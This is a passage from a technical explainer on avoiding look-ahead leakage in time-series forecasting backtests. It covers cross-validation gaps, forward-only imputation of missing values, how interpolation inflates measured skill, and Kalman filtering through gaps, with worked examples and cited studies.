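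Li then varied how many days of training data to remove on either side of each test day. The correlation was 0.34 with none removed, 0.13 with two and 0.01 with ten. Five-fold cross-validation with unshuffled folds, each a continuous block of days, gave 0.004, although it trains on as much future data as the shuffled version. In this experiment the harm came from how close the later data were to the test days, and the amount of later data hardly mattered. But the simulated returns behave the same way throughout. In a series whose behaviour changes, even distant future data give the model information about the later period.

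### Which overlaps between windows matter

Many models take a fixed window of past values as input, such as the last ten days, so the first windows of the test period reach back into the training period. This overlap is harmless because a live forecaster would also have had those values, and discarding the windows would only reduce the number of test forecasts. Overlap causes leakage when a training example contains a value that was not available at the test origin.

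Cutting a series into windows before splitting it therefore does not always leak. Suppose an analyst cuts all the windows first, then trains on those with outcomes up to day 80. For forecasts one day ahead without a delay, the first test window uses days 71 to 80 to forecast day 81, and every value in the training set was known on day 80. For forecasts three days ahead, the window that forecasts day 81 has its origin on day 78. The training set includes outcomes from days 79 and 80, which were not yet known on day 78, so the missing gap causes a leak here too. Cross-validation is worse because it also trains on windows from after the test fold, and the first of these windows include the test outcomes in their inputs.

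Other tasks need a wider gap. *Marginal Calibration Masks Generator Differences in Held-Out Evaluation of Multivariate Time Series* (2026) compares artificial week-long weather sequences with real ones from a held-out period. Because it evaluates whole sequences, any hour shared by a training sequence and a held-out one is a leak. The study leaves 168 hours between the training and held-out periods and discards every sequence that overlaps the gap. Otherwise, two such sequences could have shared 167 hours.

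### An experiment on windows cut before the split

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much the order of cutting and splitting changes the error of an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time. The data were 1,462 daily mean temperatures from 2013 to 2017. They tried three validation schemes: an 80/20 split in time order, a 70/10/20 split with a validation period in the middle, and ten-fold cross-validation with unshuffled folds. In the "leaky" arm they cut the windows first and then split. In the "clean" arm they split first and cut windows within each part. They ran each set-up ten times. The table shows how much lower the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the MSE) was in the leaky arm:

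| Window, days | Days ahead | 80/20 split | 70/10/20 split | Ten-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.5% | 1.6% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.6% | 5.0% | 20.5% |

Under the simple splits, the order made a difference of at most 5%, and in one case the leaky arm did worse. Under ten-fold cross-validation, the RMSE for three days ahead was 2.30 degrees in the leaky arm and 2.89 in the clean one, so the leaky arm's MSE was 37% lower.

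The differences under the simple splits are small, as expected, because at most two training outcomes fall after the first test origin. Forecasts one day ahead have no leak, yet the arms still differ by up to 4.6%, which gives an idea of how much they vary for other reasons.

The ten-fold results are harder to interpret. Unshuffled folds keep the days in order within each fold, but the network still trains on every fold except the one under test. When the third fold is the test set, the fourth to tenth folds are training data, in both the clean and leaky arms. Only the last fold has no later training data. The experiment therefore can't show how much ten-fold cross-validation overstates the network's performance compared with a forward-only backtest.

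The two arms also use different examples. Cutting ten-day windows inside a fold of about 146 days leaves the first ten to twelve days without a forecast, so the clean arm is tested on fewer days. If the code joined the data on either side of the test fold before cutting windows, some training examples would also span a gap of almost five months, which could raise the clean arm's error.

Some of the averages look unstable. In the clean arm, the RMSE for two days ahead had a standard deviation of 0.47 across runs, against 0.01 in the leaky arm. The leaky arm also did better two days ahead (1.68) than one day ahead (1.86), which is odd, because temperature is normally harder to forecast further ahead. The result for three days ahead is too large to be noise between runs, but the 20.5% is safer to read as a difference between two pipelines than as the size of a leak. A cleaner experiment would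 score the same days in both arms, train only on the past, and change nothing but the late training examples.

### Series that reveal each other's future

Machine-learning forecasters often fit one model to many series. If each series has its own cutoff, information can leak, because the training data for one series may extend past the test origin of another. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a shock such as COVID-19, which hits every series. If the training data for one series include the shock, the model can learn about it before forecasting another series whose training data end earlier. They note that this can easily happen in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, whose series are not aligned in time.

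Suppose many shops' daily sales have variance 1 and are independent from one day to the next, but any two shops' sales on the same day have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because of the weather. Past sales then don't help to forecast future sales. A forecaster who knows one other shop's sales on the target day can reach a skill of 0.6² = 0.36, and one who knows the average of very many shops can get close to 0.6. A model can gain part of this skill if its inputs identify the date.

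All the series need the same calendar cutoff, even if some shops are kept for training and others for testing. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) argues that leakage can arise between any correlated series that overlap in time, whichever of them are in the training set. Gogas's application splits such data by date, with all units together. The gap rule must still use each series' own publication delay. The cutoff must also apply to any data used to pretrain the model, which is much harder to check.

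### When ordinary cross-validation can be valid

Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models if the errors are uncorrelated. Roughly, if the recent values of a series contain all the past information that helps predict the next one, the error in each row is unrelated to the errors in the others. Training on later rows then gives the model no more of an advantage on a held-out row than training on earlier ones. In their tests, k-fold compared well with both evaluation on a final held-out period and cross-validation that removes neighbouring rows. It also uses every observation for both training and testing, which helps when a series is short.

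An analyst can check the condition on the errors. In *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that runs the procedure and then applies the Ljung–Box test for correlation in the residuals. If the test is significant, the model has missed some of the pattern, and they advise against using the cross-validated errors because these may be too low.

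Forecasts more than one step ahead generally don't meet this condition. Two week-ahead forecasts made on consecutive days are affected by mostly the same unexpected events, so their errors are correlated even if the model is perfect. Li's 20-day targets are therefore not a counterexample to Bergmeir and colleagues. This correlation may also partly explain why Albelali and Ahmed's ten-fold differences jump between one and two days ahead.

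The result also doesn't apply to models that use other series as inputs. Nor does it apply to models that carry a running state through the whole series, such as exponential smoothing, because they can't simply skip a missing fold.

The result also assumes that the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, tested this assumption on simulated autoregressions with slowly drifting coefficients. Cross-validation gave the most accurate error estimates when there was no drift, but often gave the least accurate with even fairly small drift. On daily prices of S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2015, shuffled cross-validation did worst and forward-only schemes did best, with a difference of about 10% of the estimated error. Hewamalage and colleagues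 note that no scheme, including forward-only testing, can account for a sudden break after the data end.

Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, disputes the result even where its conditions hold. In the autoregression y(t) = ρy(t−1) + ε(t), holding out the row for day t leaves the row for day t + 1 in the training set. That row's input is y(t), which contains ε(t), so the estimate of ρ depends slightly on an error that should have been held out. This bias disappears as the series gets longer, but in a short series it can differ between models and change which one scores best. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't measure it, so it isn't clear how much it matters for short series, where k-fold is most attractive.

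An analyst with a short series can still use k-fold to choose settings without look-ahead leakage by running it entirely within the training period. On day 601 in the schedule above, the forecaster already had every example up to day 593 and could have shuffled them in any order. The folds may give too low an error or favour the wrong setting, but a forecaster on day 601 could have made the same mistake, so the test forecasts are still free of leakage. Li recommends this arrangement, with gaps around the inner folds and a final forward-only test that is not used to make any choices.

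## Filling missing values from past observations

Even a correct snapshot can have gaps. On Wednesday evening the baker's record has sales for Monday and Tuesday but not for Wednesday, because the bookkeeper is away. Gaps also appear when sensors fail, shares go for days without a trade, or companies leave lines of their accounts blank. Many forecasting models can't run with an empty cell, so the analyst has to drop the row or fill in a number.

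Dropping incomplete rows rarely works when a model has many inputs. Chen and McCoy (2022), in *Missing Values and the Dimensionality of Expected Returns*, examined 125 published predictors of stock returns and found that keeping only the stocks with all 125 would discard more than 99% of the data.

Forward-only imputation fills a missing value using only information available by that value's date. For example, if a shop's sales for Wednesday are missing, the fill may use Tuesday's sales, or another shop's Wednesday sales if they have already arrived, but not Thursday's sales.

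### Five ways to fill a gap

The table lists the common forward-only methods. Here x(t) is the missing value, k the number of days since the last observation, m the length of the season, μ the long-run mean, φ the correlation between one day's value and the next, and z another series.

| Method | Fill for x(t) | Works best for | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | x(t−k) | slow series, such as a company's total assets | the gap is long or the series swings back quickly |
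| Last value from the same season | x(t−m) | strong weekly or yearly patterns | the day is a holiday or the level has changed |
| Past mean | average of the values observed before t | series that return quickly to a stable level | the level drifts |
| Autoregressive forecast | μ + φᵏ(x(t−k) − μ) | series that return slowly to a stable level | μ or φ has changed |
| Regression on another series | a + b·z(t) | closely related series that arrive on time | both series go missing together |

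How fast a carried value goes stale depends on how quickly the series forgets its past. Suppose a series has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between values k days apart is 0.9ᵏ. The mean squared error of the fill is 2(1 − 0.9ᵏ) for the last value carried forward, 1 for the mean, and 1 − 0.9²ᵏ for the autoregressive forecast:

| Days since last observation | Carried forward | Mean | Autoregressive |
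|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 14 | 1.54 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

After one day, carrying the last value forward is almost as accurate as using the autoregressive forecast. After a week, it is worse than using the mean. In any stationary series, carrying forward becomes worse than the mean once the correlation between the missing value and the last observation falls below one half. The autoregressive forecast avoids this by moving towards the mean as the gap gets longer. A Kalman filter does the same for more complicated models.

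Seasonal filling suits a bakery that sells far more on Saturdays than on Fridays, because it fills a missing Saturday from past Saturdays. Copying one past Saturday also copies that day's noise, which averaging several Saturdays reduces. If each Saturday's sales are a fixed average plus independent noise with variance σ², copying last Saturday gives an error variance of 2σ², while averaging the last four Saturdays gives 1.25σ².

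Like the past mean of a stable series, a regression on another series doesn't get worse as the gap gets longer. If two shops' sales have a correlation of 0.6, filling one from the other leaves an error variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, whether the gap is one day or thirty. Weak correlations help very little. Chen and McCoy found that almost all the correlations between their stock predictors lay between −0.25 and 0.25, and at 0.25 one predictor removes only 6% of another's variance. That is why, in their portfolio tests, filling gaps with the average across stocks in the same month worked about as well as the standard expectation-maximization algorithm, which estimates each missing predictor from all the observed ones. The algorithm did clearly better only when they reduced the predictors to 20 or fewer combined variables.

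### Fitting the fill, and what "backward" means

All of these methods except plain copying require an estimate, even if only of a mean, and that estimate must also come from past data. Suppose the baker's sales average 100 loaves a day for a year and 200 the next, after a second shop opens. An analyst who fills gaps with the mean of the whole record puts about 150 into every gap in the first year, and a model can learn from those values that sales are going to rise.

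A safe routine is to compute each fill on its own date, store it with that date, and never recompute it with later data. If the real value arrives later, the as-of query returns it for forecasts made after that, while earlier forecasts keep the original fill.

Sources disagree on what "forward" and "backward" mean, so it is worth checking which observations a method uses. In pandas, the standard Python library for tables of data, "forward fill" copies the last observed value into the gap and "backward fill" copies the next one. Bryzgalova, Lerner and colleagues (2022), in *Missing Financial Data*, use the words the other way round. Their "backward" model uses the previous value and their "forward" model uses the next one, so their forward model leaks future information even though forward filling in pandas does not.

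Forward filling has nothing to copy into the cells before a series' first observation, so analysts often add a backward fill afterwards. This puts a future value in every one of those cells. The leakage can affect many cells, since around a third of the missing values in Bryzgalova and colleagues' data fall at the start of a company's record. They recommend filling these gaps from the company's other figures for the same month. Analysts can also leave the cells empty and start using the series later.

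### Masks and stale values

Once the analyst has filled the gaps, a model can't tell a real 120 from a filled one. A missingness mask is an extra input that marks the difference, here with 1 for an observed value and 0 for a fill. The age of the value is another useful input. It is 0 on a day with an observation and otherwise one more than the day before. If the baker's sales for Wednesday and Thursday are both missing, forward filling gives:

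| Day | Recorded sales | Filled series | Mask | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 100 | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 120 | 120 | 1 | 0 |
| Wednesday | – | 120 | 0 | 1 |
| Thursday | – | 120 | 0 | 2 |
| Friday | 108 | 108 | 1 | 0 |

In the autoregressive example, the best forecast for tomorrow gives today's value a weight of 0.9 if it was observed today, but only 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 if it was carried forward from two days ago. A linear model without the mask or the value's age has to use one compromise weight for both cases. The mask's coding also needs checking because it varies. Bryzgalova and colleagues use 1 for an observed value, while other authors use 1 for a missing one.

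The mask must come from the same snapshot as the data. In the earlier example, Wednesday's sales arrived on Thursday morning, so their mask was 0 on Wednesday evening but is 1 in the finished record. An analyst who computes the mask once from the finished record gives the model information that wasn't available on Wednesday evening, usually along with the late value itself.

Most analysts also limit how long they carry a value forward. In the autoregressive example, the limit should be six days, because the mean is the better fill from the seventh day on. For a real series, the analyst can estimate the correlations on the training data and find where they drop below one half, or tune the limit on the validation period. Past the limit, the analyst can fill with the past mean, while the mask still marks the value as missing and the age still gives the time since the last observation.

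Stale values cause a different problem when they are used as forecast targets. Companies publish most accounting figures quarterly, so carrying them forward month by month makes two of every three monthly changes exactly zero. Bryzgalova and colleagues do not treat these copies as monthly observations because they would make the series trivially predictable. A backtest should score forecasts only against observed values.

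### Gaps that carry information

Values often don't go missing at random. In Bryzgalova and colleagues' data, companies with unusually high or low values of a characteristic had missing values about twice as often as companies in the middle (29% against 14%). Gaps also came in blocks that lasted one to two years on average. Knowing whether the previous value was missing helped them predict which values would be missing in the middle of a company's record, raising the AUC on later data from 0.73 to 0.94.

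The gaps were also related to returns. Stocks with a recorded earnings-to-price ratio earned more than twice as much per year as those without one. A model may therefore forecast better with the mask than without it, which is legitimate if the forecaster could see the gap at the time. However, the relationship may not last. If a weather station loses power in storms, missing readings predict high winds, but they stop doing so once someone installs a battery.

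A forecaster can't know how a gap will end. Bryzgalova and colleagues sort gaps by whether they come at the start, in the middle or at the end of a company's record. This is useful for describing the data, but a gap is "in the middle" only if the company reports the figure again later. Using the label as a model input would therefore leak the fact that the company survives long enough to do so. A gap's total length also leaks future information, but a model can safely use its length so far.

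Informative gaps also affect how to test an imputation method. The usual test hides some known values, fills them in and compares the results with the originals. If the real gaps last a year but the test hides single days, carrying the last value forward will look much better than it is.

### How interpolation makes gaps look helpful

Linear interpolation, probably the most common way to fill in missing values in a time series, draws a straight line between the observations on either side of a gap. It can't be computed during the gap because the later observation hasn't been made yet.

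In this example, y(t) is a random walk whose steps are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and every fifth value is missing. The forecast for each day is the previous day's value, or its filled value if it is missing. Only days with observed values are scored, so each five-day cycle has four scored days, and only one of them follows a gap. Day 0 is the missing day.

With complete data, every forecast misses by one step and the MSE is 1.

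Forward filling sets the value for day 0 to y(−1). The forecast for day 1 then has an error of two steps, with variance 2, and the other three forecasts each have an error of one step, with variance 1. The MSE is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25.

With interpolation, the value for day 0 is (y(−1) + y(1))/2. The forecast for day 1 has the error

y(1) − (y(−1) + y(1))/2 = (y(1) − y(−1))/2,

which has variance 2/4 = 0.5. The MSE is (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.875.

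The forecasts therefore look better with a fifth of the data missing than with none missing, which can't be right. The correct error is 1.25, so the error of 0.875 under interpolation gives a false skill of 1 − 0.875/1.25 = 0.30.

A model with two lags can do better still. After a gap its inputs are the filled value x(0) and the one before it, y(−1), and the target is exactly

y(1) = 2x(0) − y(−1).

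A model can use the future values only if it can identify the rows that follow a gap. A single linear regression over all rows applies the same weights to every row, so it gains almost nothing from these values, and its MSE is about 0.85. If the model also receives the mask and can apply different weights after a gap, the error on those rows drops to 0 and the overall MSE drops to 0.75. The mask is harmless in itself, but here it marks where the future values are.

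Longer gaps make the leakage from interpolation worse. If g values in a row are missing, the last-value forecast for the first day after the gap has an error variance of g + 1 with forward filling and 1/(g + 1) with interpolation. After a six-day outage, the variances are 7 and 1/7. Interpolation therefore makes a day that should be among the hardest to forecast look like one of the easiest in a backtest. An analyst can check for this by scoring the days after gaps separately.

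Scoring the filled values as targets would have hidden the problem. With forward filling, the forecast and the filled target for day 0 are both y(−1), so the error is 0 and the MSE over all five days is (0 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 1. Forward filling would then seem not to increase the error. With interpolation, the MSE would be 0.8.

When the model is in use, day 1 hasn't happened yet, so the software has to fill day 0 some other way. If it carries y(−1) forward, the last-value forecast and the formula 2x(0) − y(−1) both give y(−1), with an MSE of 1.25. In a random walk, the user loses only the false skill. In other series, a model trained on interpolated data can be worse than having no model, as a later example shows.

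### What the next value adds in company accounts

Gaps in real data are easier to fill than gaps in a random walk, because other series can help. Bryzgalova and colleagues collected 45 characteristics of 22,630 US stocks, such as total assets and the ratio of book value to market value, for each month from January 1967 to December 2020. Using the data after 1977, they compared methods that fill gaps from past values only with methods that also use future values. They replaced each value with its rank among all stocks that month, scaled from −0.5 to 0.5, so an error of 0.1 equals ten places in a ranking of 100 stocks.

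Their main past-only model, local B-XS, combines two of the methods in the first table: an autoregressive forecast and a regression on other series. For each month it goes like this:

1. Use the observed values to find six factors, which are combined variables that summarise how the characteristics vary together across companies.
2. For each characteristic, regress this month's observed values on last month's values and the six factors.
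3. Use the regression to fill the missing values.

A "local" model estimates each month's coefficients from that month alone. The global BF-XS model estimates its coefficients from all months together and also takes next month's value as an input. Global B-XS also uses global coefficients but leaves out next month's value, so comparing the two models shows what that value adds.

To measure the errors, Bryzgalova and colleagues hid 10% of the known values, either at random or in blocks of twelve months, and filled them. Their figures changed between the drafts of May 2022 and January 2023, so the table gives the RMSE from both:

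| Method | Random gaps, 2022 | Random gaps, 2023 | Year-long gaps, 2022 | Year-long gaps, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all stocks | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Previous value | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Local autoregression | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Local factors only | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Local B-XS | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Global B-XS | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
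| Global BF-XS | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement over median imputation requires no future data. The past-only model roughly halves the error of median imputation for random gaps, while using the next value as well lowers the RMSE by only another 0.01, a 12–14% reduction in MSE.

The next value matters more for year-long gaps, but it is hard to say how much, because using it lowers the MSE by about 20% in the 2022 draft and about half in the 2023 draft. The 2023 figure is odd because Bryzgalova and colleagues report a lower error for BF-XS on year-long gaps (0.10) than on random ones (0.13), even though the next observation is usually further away in a long gap. In the 2022 draft, long gaps had higher errors, as expected.

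Local and global B-XS have the same error to two decimals. Estimating the coefficients from all months made hardly any difference here because the relationships between the characteristics were stable over decades. Bryzgalova and colleagues conclude that using future values as inputs causes the more serious bias. This fits their regressions, in which BF-XS splits the weight that B-XS gives to the previous value about equally between the previous and next values.

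The right mix of previous value and factors depends on the series. For characteristics that change slowly, the model relies mainly on the previous value. A stock's idiosyncratic volatility, which is how much its price moves independently of the market, changes quickly, so the model gives 90% of the weight to the factors.

These are errors in the fills, and the experiment doesn't show how much BF-XS would inflate a forecast's measured skill. The accuracy of a fill is a poor guide to that inflation. In the random walk, interpolation halves the MSE of the filled value, from 1 to 0.5, but it also creates the false skill. A researcher who picks the imputation method with the lowest error will tend to pick one that uses future observations.

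Leakage can also distort comparisons that judge a filling method by the forecasts it leads to. *ACT-Tensor* (2025) evaluates a method for filling financial data partly by the accuracy of return forecasts and the profits of trading strategies built on the filled data. These measures are closer to what an investor cares about than the error of the fills. But using later values to fill earlier cells can raise these profits too, so the comparison is fair only if every method gets the same information at each forecast origin.

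### When training inputs are better than live ones

Forward-only imputation is stricter than the basic rule requires. A forecast made on Friday may use everything known by Friday, including Thursday's sales to estimate a missing value for Wednesday. On day 1,000, an analyst training a model may likewise interpolate all earlier gaps, as long as the observations on both sides of each gap have arrived by then.

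Filling gaps in the training data using later observations gives the model better inputs in training than it will get in use. In a live forecast made just after a value goes missing, the gap can be filled only from past observations, whereas the fill in the corresponding training row contains information about the value being forecast.

Suppose the baker's daily sales vary independently around a known mean with variance 1, so the best forecast is the mean, with an MSE of 1. Every fifth value is missing. The analyst fills the gaps in the training data by interpolation and trains a model on the last two values and the mask. After a gap, the model learns the exact rule given earlier, target = 2x(0) − y(−1). On other days it learns to forecast the mean.

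In the test period, the analyst correctly fills gaps by carrying the last value forward. After a gap, the rule now gives 2y(−1) − y(−1) = y(−1), and the error variance is 2 instead of 1. The test MSE is (2 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25, a skill of −0.25 relative to the mean. The backtest is accurate, since the model will have the same skill in use, but the model itself is bad, only because of how the gaps in the training data were filled.

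If the validation rows also come from the interpolated data, the model's skill on them is +0.25. The analyst would then wrongly prefer this model to one that always forecasts the mean.

As with revised data, each training row should contain the inputs that a forecaster would have had on that row's date. Forward-only imputation does this with one filled column for the whole record. The alternative is to rerun the imputation at every origin, using only the data up to that origin. If Wednesday's value is missing, the row for Friday then has an interpolated value for Wednesday, while the row for Wednesday has Tuesday's value carried forward. This uses more of the available information but requires a separate copy of the recent data for every origin. It gains nothing for a random walk, because only the last observation matters, but it can help when the observations are noisy and the model uses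 many past days.

A delay between the data and the decision has a similar effect. In their portfolio tests, Bryzgalova and colleagues use each characteristic six months late, to make sure that investors would have had it. An investor deciding in July therefore uses January's figure. If that figure is missing, filling it from February's would not leak as long as February's had been published by July, which is likely. Bryzgalova and colleagues still use the past-only model, which is simpler to defend.

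### Neural networks that fill gaps

The difference between the two approaches matters most for neural networks, because many of them fill gaps internally and the user never sees the filled column.

A one-directional network reads the series in time order, so its fill for a day depends only on that day and earlier ones. GRU-D, a recurrent network from 2018, works this way. It takes the mask and the age as inputs, and as the last observation gets older, it moves the fill from that observation towards the variable's mean. This is close to the autoregressive fill, but GRU-D learns the speed of decay along with the rest of the model. The mean and the decay still have to come from the training period.

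BRITS, a bidirectional network from 2018, runs one recurrent network forwards through the series and another backwards, then combines their estimates. Attention-based networks let each position draw on every other position, so they are also bidirectional unless the designer blocks access to later positions.

Whether a bidirectional network leaks depends on where its input ends. If the analyst gives the network a window that stops at the forecast origin, every value in it was already available, so the network can legitimately fill day 10 of the window from day 11. If the analyst runs the network over the whole record before cutting the windows, future values get into the inputs, as they do with linear interpolation. This leak can reach much further than the next observation, which is as far as linear interpolation looks, because the network may carry information back from anywhere later in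 the series.

An analyst can easily test for leakage by changing all the values after a cutoff date, rerunning the imputation, and comparing the old and new fills up to that date. If any of them differ, the method has used later data. The network's parameters must stay fixed during this test, so the analyst has to check separately that they were learned only from data before the cutoff.

### Is a little future information worth its bias?

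In *Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff*, Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) dispute that all information from after the cutoff must be kept out. They agree that filling gaps from the whole record can invalidate a backtest, even if every later step is correct. But when much of the training data is missing, fills based on the training period alone are very noisy, and they argue that a small amount of later data can reduce the noise by more than it adds in bias.

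The bias can be large, as a calculation with their portfolio rule shows. Suppose there are ten unrelated assets, each with a true mean return of 0 and a daily variance of 1. Half of the 100 training days are missing for each asset, and the 100 test days are complete. The analyst fills each gap with the asset's average over all 150 observed returns. If a is its average observed return in training and b its average in the test period, the fill is a/3 + 2b/3, and the average of the filled training data is

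v = (a + a/3 + 2b/3)/2 = 2a/3 + b/3.

The training average v now includes a third of the test result b. The portfolio invests in proportion to v, scaled so that its daily variance is 1. The variance of v is 0.01 and its covariance with b is 0.01/3, so an asset with training average v has an expected return of v/3 in the test period. Over ten assets, the portfolio's expected return is about 0.10 a day. Annualised over 252 trading days, that is a Sharpe ratio (mean return divided by standard deviation) of about 1.6, even though the assets earn nothing on average. If missing values are filled using the training period alone, the portfolio's expected return is 0.

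Blanchet and colleagues seek a compromise between these two fills. They assume that each asset's daily return is a fixed but unknown mean plus independent normal noise with known covariances. Their method has three stages.

First, it computes several posterior distributions for the mean returns, each describing what one should believe about those means after seeing some of the data. The first posterior uses only the training period, the last uses the whole record including the test period, and the others stop at dates in between. Suppose there is one asset with return variance 1, with 50 observed returns averaging 0.10 in the training period and 150 averaging 0.16 in the full record. With no prior opinion about the mean, the first posterior has mean 0.10 and variance 1/50, and the last has mean 0.16 and variance 1/150.

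Then it combines them into one consensus posterior, using weights that add up to 1. In the version based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, the weights apply to the precisions, meaning one over the variance. With a weight of λ on the full record, the consensus has

precision = 50(1 − λ) + 150λ

mean = (50(1 − λ) × 0.10 + 150λ × 0.16) / precision.

The last stage chooses the weights. The analyst sets a limit δ on how far the consensus mean may move from the training-only posterior mean, and the method finds the weights that give the consensus the smallest variance within that limit. With δ = 0.03, the mean may rise to 0.13. This gives λ = 0.25 and a precision of 75, so the variance drops by a third, from 1/50 to 1/75, and the mean moves halfway to the full-record value. With δ = 0 the mean can't move, and with a large enough δ the method uses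 the full record.

To fill the gaps, the method draws mean returns at random from the consensus posterior, then adjusts each filled value for the returns of other assets on the same day. Repeating this gives many filled versions of the data. An earlier paper, *Time-Series Imputation with Wasserstein Interpolation for Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* (Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), combined only the training-only and full-record posteriors. The later paper finds that adding posteriors for the dates in between gives a better trade-off between look-ahead bias and variance.

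### How well the compromise worked

Blanchet and colleagues tested the method by building a portfolio from each filled training set. They compared its average return in the test period with its return in a later period whose data no posterior had used. The difference measures how much the test period overstated the portfolio's later performance. Their score is the square of the average overstatement plus the variance of the difference across the random fills, and lower is better. If the test period understated the return, the first term is 0.

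In simulations with ten stocks, training data were hidden in four ways: completely at random, at random with different rates for different stocks, in one block at the start, and whenever a return was large. In all four, the best score came from an intermediate limit δ, which allowed some use of later data but not the full record.

The next experiment used real daily returns from ten large US companies in 2015–16 and ten industry portfolios in 2017–18. It used 200 training days, 100 test days and 100 further days. An intermediate limit on later data was again best in most cases. For the individual companies, though, later data mostly reduced the variance only slightly, and the increase in bias mattered more. For the industry portfolios, the best limit was small when returns were missing at random, and larger when they were missing in blocks or because they were large.

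These results support the claim that some later data can improve the score, but it is less clear that the score measures what a backtest is meant to measure. The variance in the score comes only from the random draws used to fill the gaps. An analyst can make this variance as small as desired without any later data, by averaging the fills from many draws of the training-only posterior and building one portfolio from the average. This largely removes the reason for accepting some bias.

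One kind of noise remains, because 50 returns give a worse estimate of the mean than 150. But an investor at the end of the training period would have had the same 50 returns. A backtest should show that a portfolio chosen from poor estimates does worse. If the analyst removes the noise with returns from the test period, the backtest uses information that no investor could have had when choosing the portfolio.

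Choosing δ is also a problem. Blanchet and colleagues suggest cross-validation or minimising the estimated score, and in their experiments they could see how the score varied with δ because they had a further period of returns. A live investor on the last training day has no later returns, so the full-record posterior doesn't exist and the method can only work as it does at δ = 0. The limit also applies to the estimated means and not directly to the effect on a forecast, so a flexible model might detect a trace of later returns in the filled-in values even if the means have hardly moved.

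Strict exclusion is therefore the better rule for measuring how a method would have performed in use. When the training data are too sparse for useful fills, the analyst can start testing later, use more forecast origins, or give rows with filled inputs less weight when fitting the model. Freyberger, Hoeppner and colleagues (2025) combine filled inputs with weighted regression in this way in *Missing Data in Asset Pricing Panels*. In simulations, their method did almost as well as a statistically efficient one that takes much more computing.

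The compromise makes more sense when nobody will treat the result as a forecast record, for example in a study of which assets had the highest average returns over the whole period. After the backtest, when the analyst fits a final model for live use, the test period is also in the past, so its values can help fill older gaps, as long as the model still trains on inputs like those it will get in live use.

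## Running a Kalman filter through gaps in the data

Even when given a mask and the value's age, a forecasting model has to learn from examples how much weight to give an old value. The Kalman filter (Kalman, 1960) calculates that weight from assumptions about how the series moves. It doesn't need missing values to be filled in, and each estimate uses only observations up to its date. Future data can still leak in through the quantities that the analyst has to estimate before running the filter.

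### The local-level model

A state-space model consists of one equation for how a hidden state moves and another for how the observations depend on it. The local-level model is among the simplest. Suppose the baker's underlying demand for rye loaves is a level μ(t) that drifts from day to day, and that sales y(t) are a noisy measurement of it:

y(t) = μ(t) + ε(t), where the noise ε has variance R = 1

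μ(t) = μ(t−1) + η(t), where the step η has variance Q = 0.5.

The noise and the steps have mean 0 and are independent of each other and over time. At the end of each day the filter stores an estimate m of the level and the variance P of that estimate's error. The next day it makes two calculations.

Predict, before looking at the day's sales:

m′ = m

P′ = P + Q

Update, once the sales are in:

v = y − m′

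S = P′ + R

K = P′/S

new m = m′ + Kv

new P = (1 − K)P′

The innovation v is the difference between the new observation and the filter's forecast of it, and S is the variance of v. The gain K is the fraction of the innovation that the filter adds to the predicted level to get the new estimate. K is close to 1 when the predicted level is uncertain compared with the measurement, so the estimate moves most of the way to the observation, and falls toward 0 as the measurement gets noisier.

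Most applications have several hidden quantities or several observed series, so m, y and v become vectors and the variances become matrices. The model is then x(t) = Fx(t−1) + w(t) and y(t) = Hx(t) + e(t), where F describes how the state x moves and H how the observations depend on it. Q and R are the covariance matrices of w and e. The two steps keep the same form:

m′ = Fm, P′ = FPFᵀ + Q

v = y − Hm′, S = HP′Hᵀ + R, K = P′HᵀS⁻¹

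new m = m′ + Kv, new P = (I − KH)P′.

In *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation*, Lee, Rempala and Schnell (2026) use this form to track the share of people at Ohio State University who had COVID-19 in autumn 2020. Their state holds the infection rate and its slope, the expected change by the next day. They also give each day its own R because the tests yield much less precise estimates on some days than on others.

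### Four days, two of them missing

The university did no testing on weekends, so the filter had no observations to update with on those days. The prediction step doesn't involve y, so the filter can still run it and skip the update. The predicted level and its variance become that day's filtered estimate. An observation with infinite noise variance would give the same result, because K would be 0.

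Suppose the estimate for the rye loaves on Sunday evening is 10, with variance 0.5. The shop sells 12 on Monday, nobody records the sales on Tuesday and Wednesday, and it sells 14 on Thursday.

| Day | Sales | Predicted level | Its variance | Gain | Filtered level | Its variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 12 | 10 | 1.0 | 1/2 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | – | 11 | 1.0 | – | 11 | 1.0 |
| Wednesday | – | 11 | 1.5 | – | 11 | 1.5 |
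| Thursday | 14 | 11 | 2.0 | 2/3 | 13 | 0.667 |

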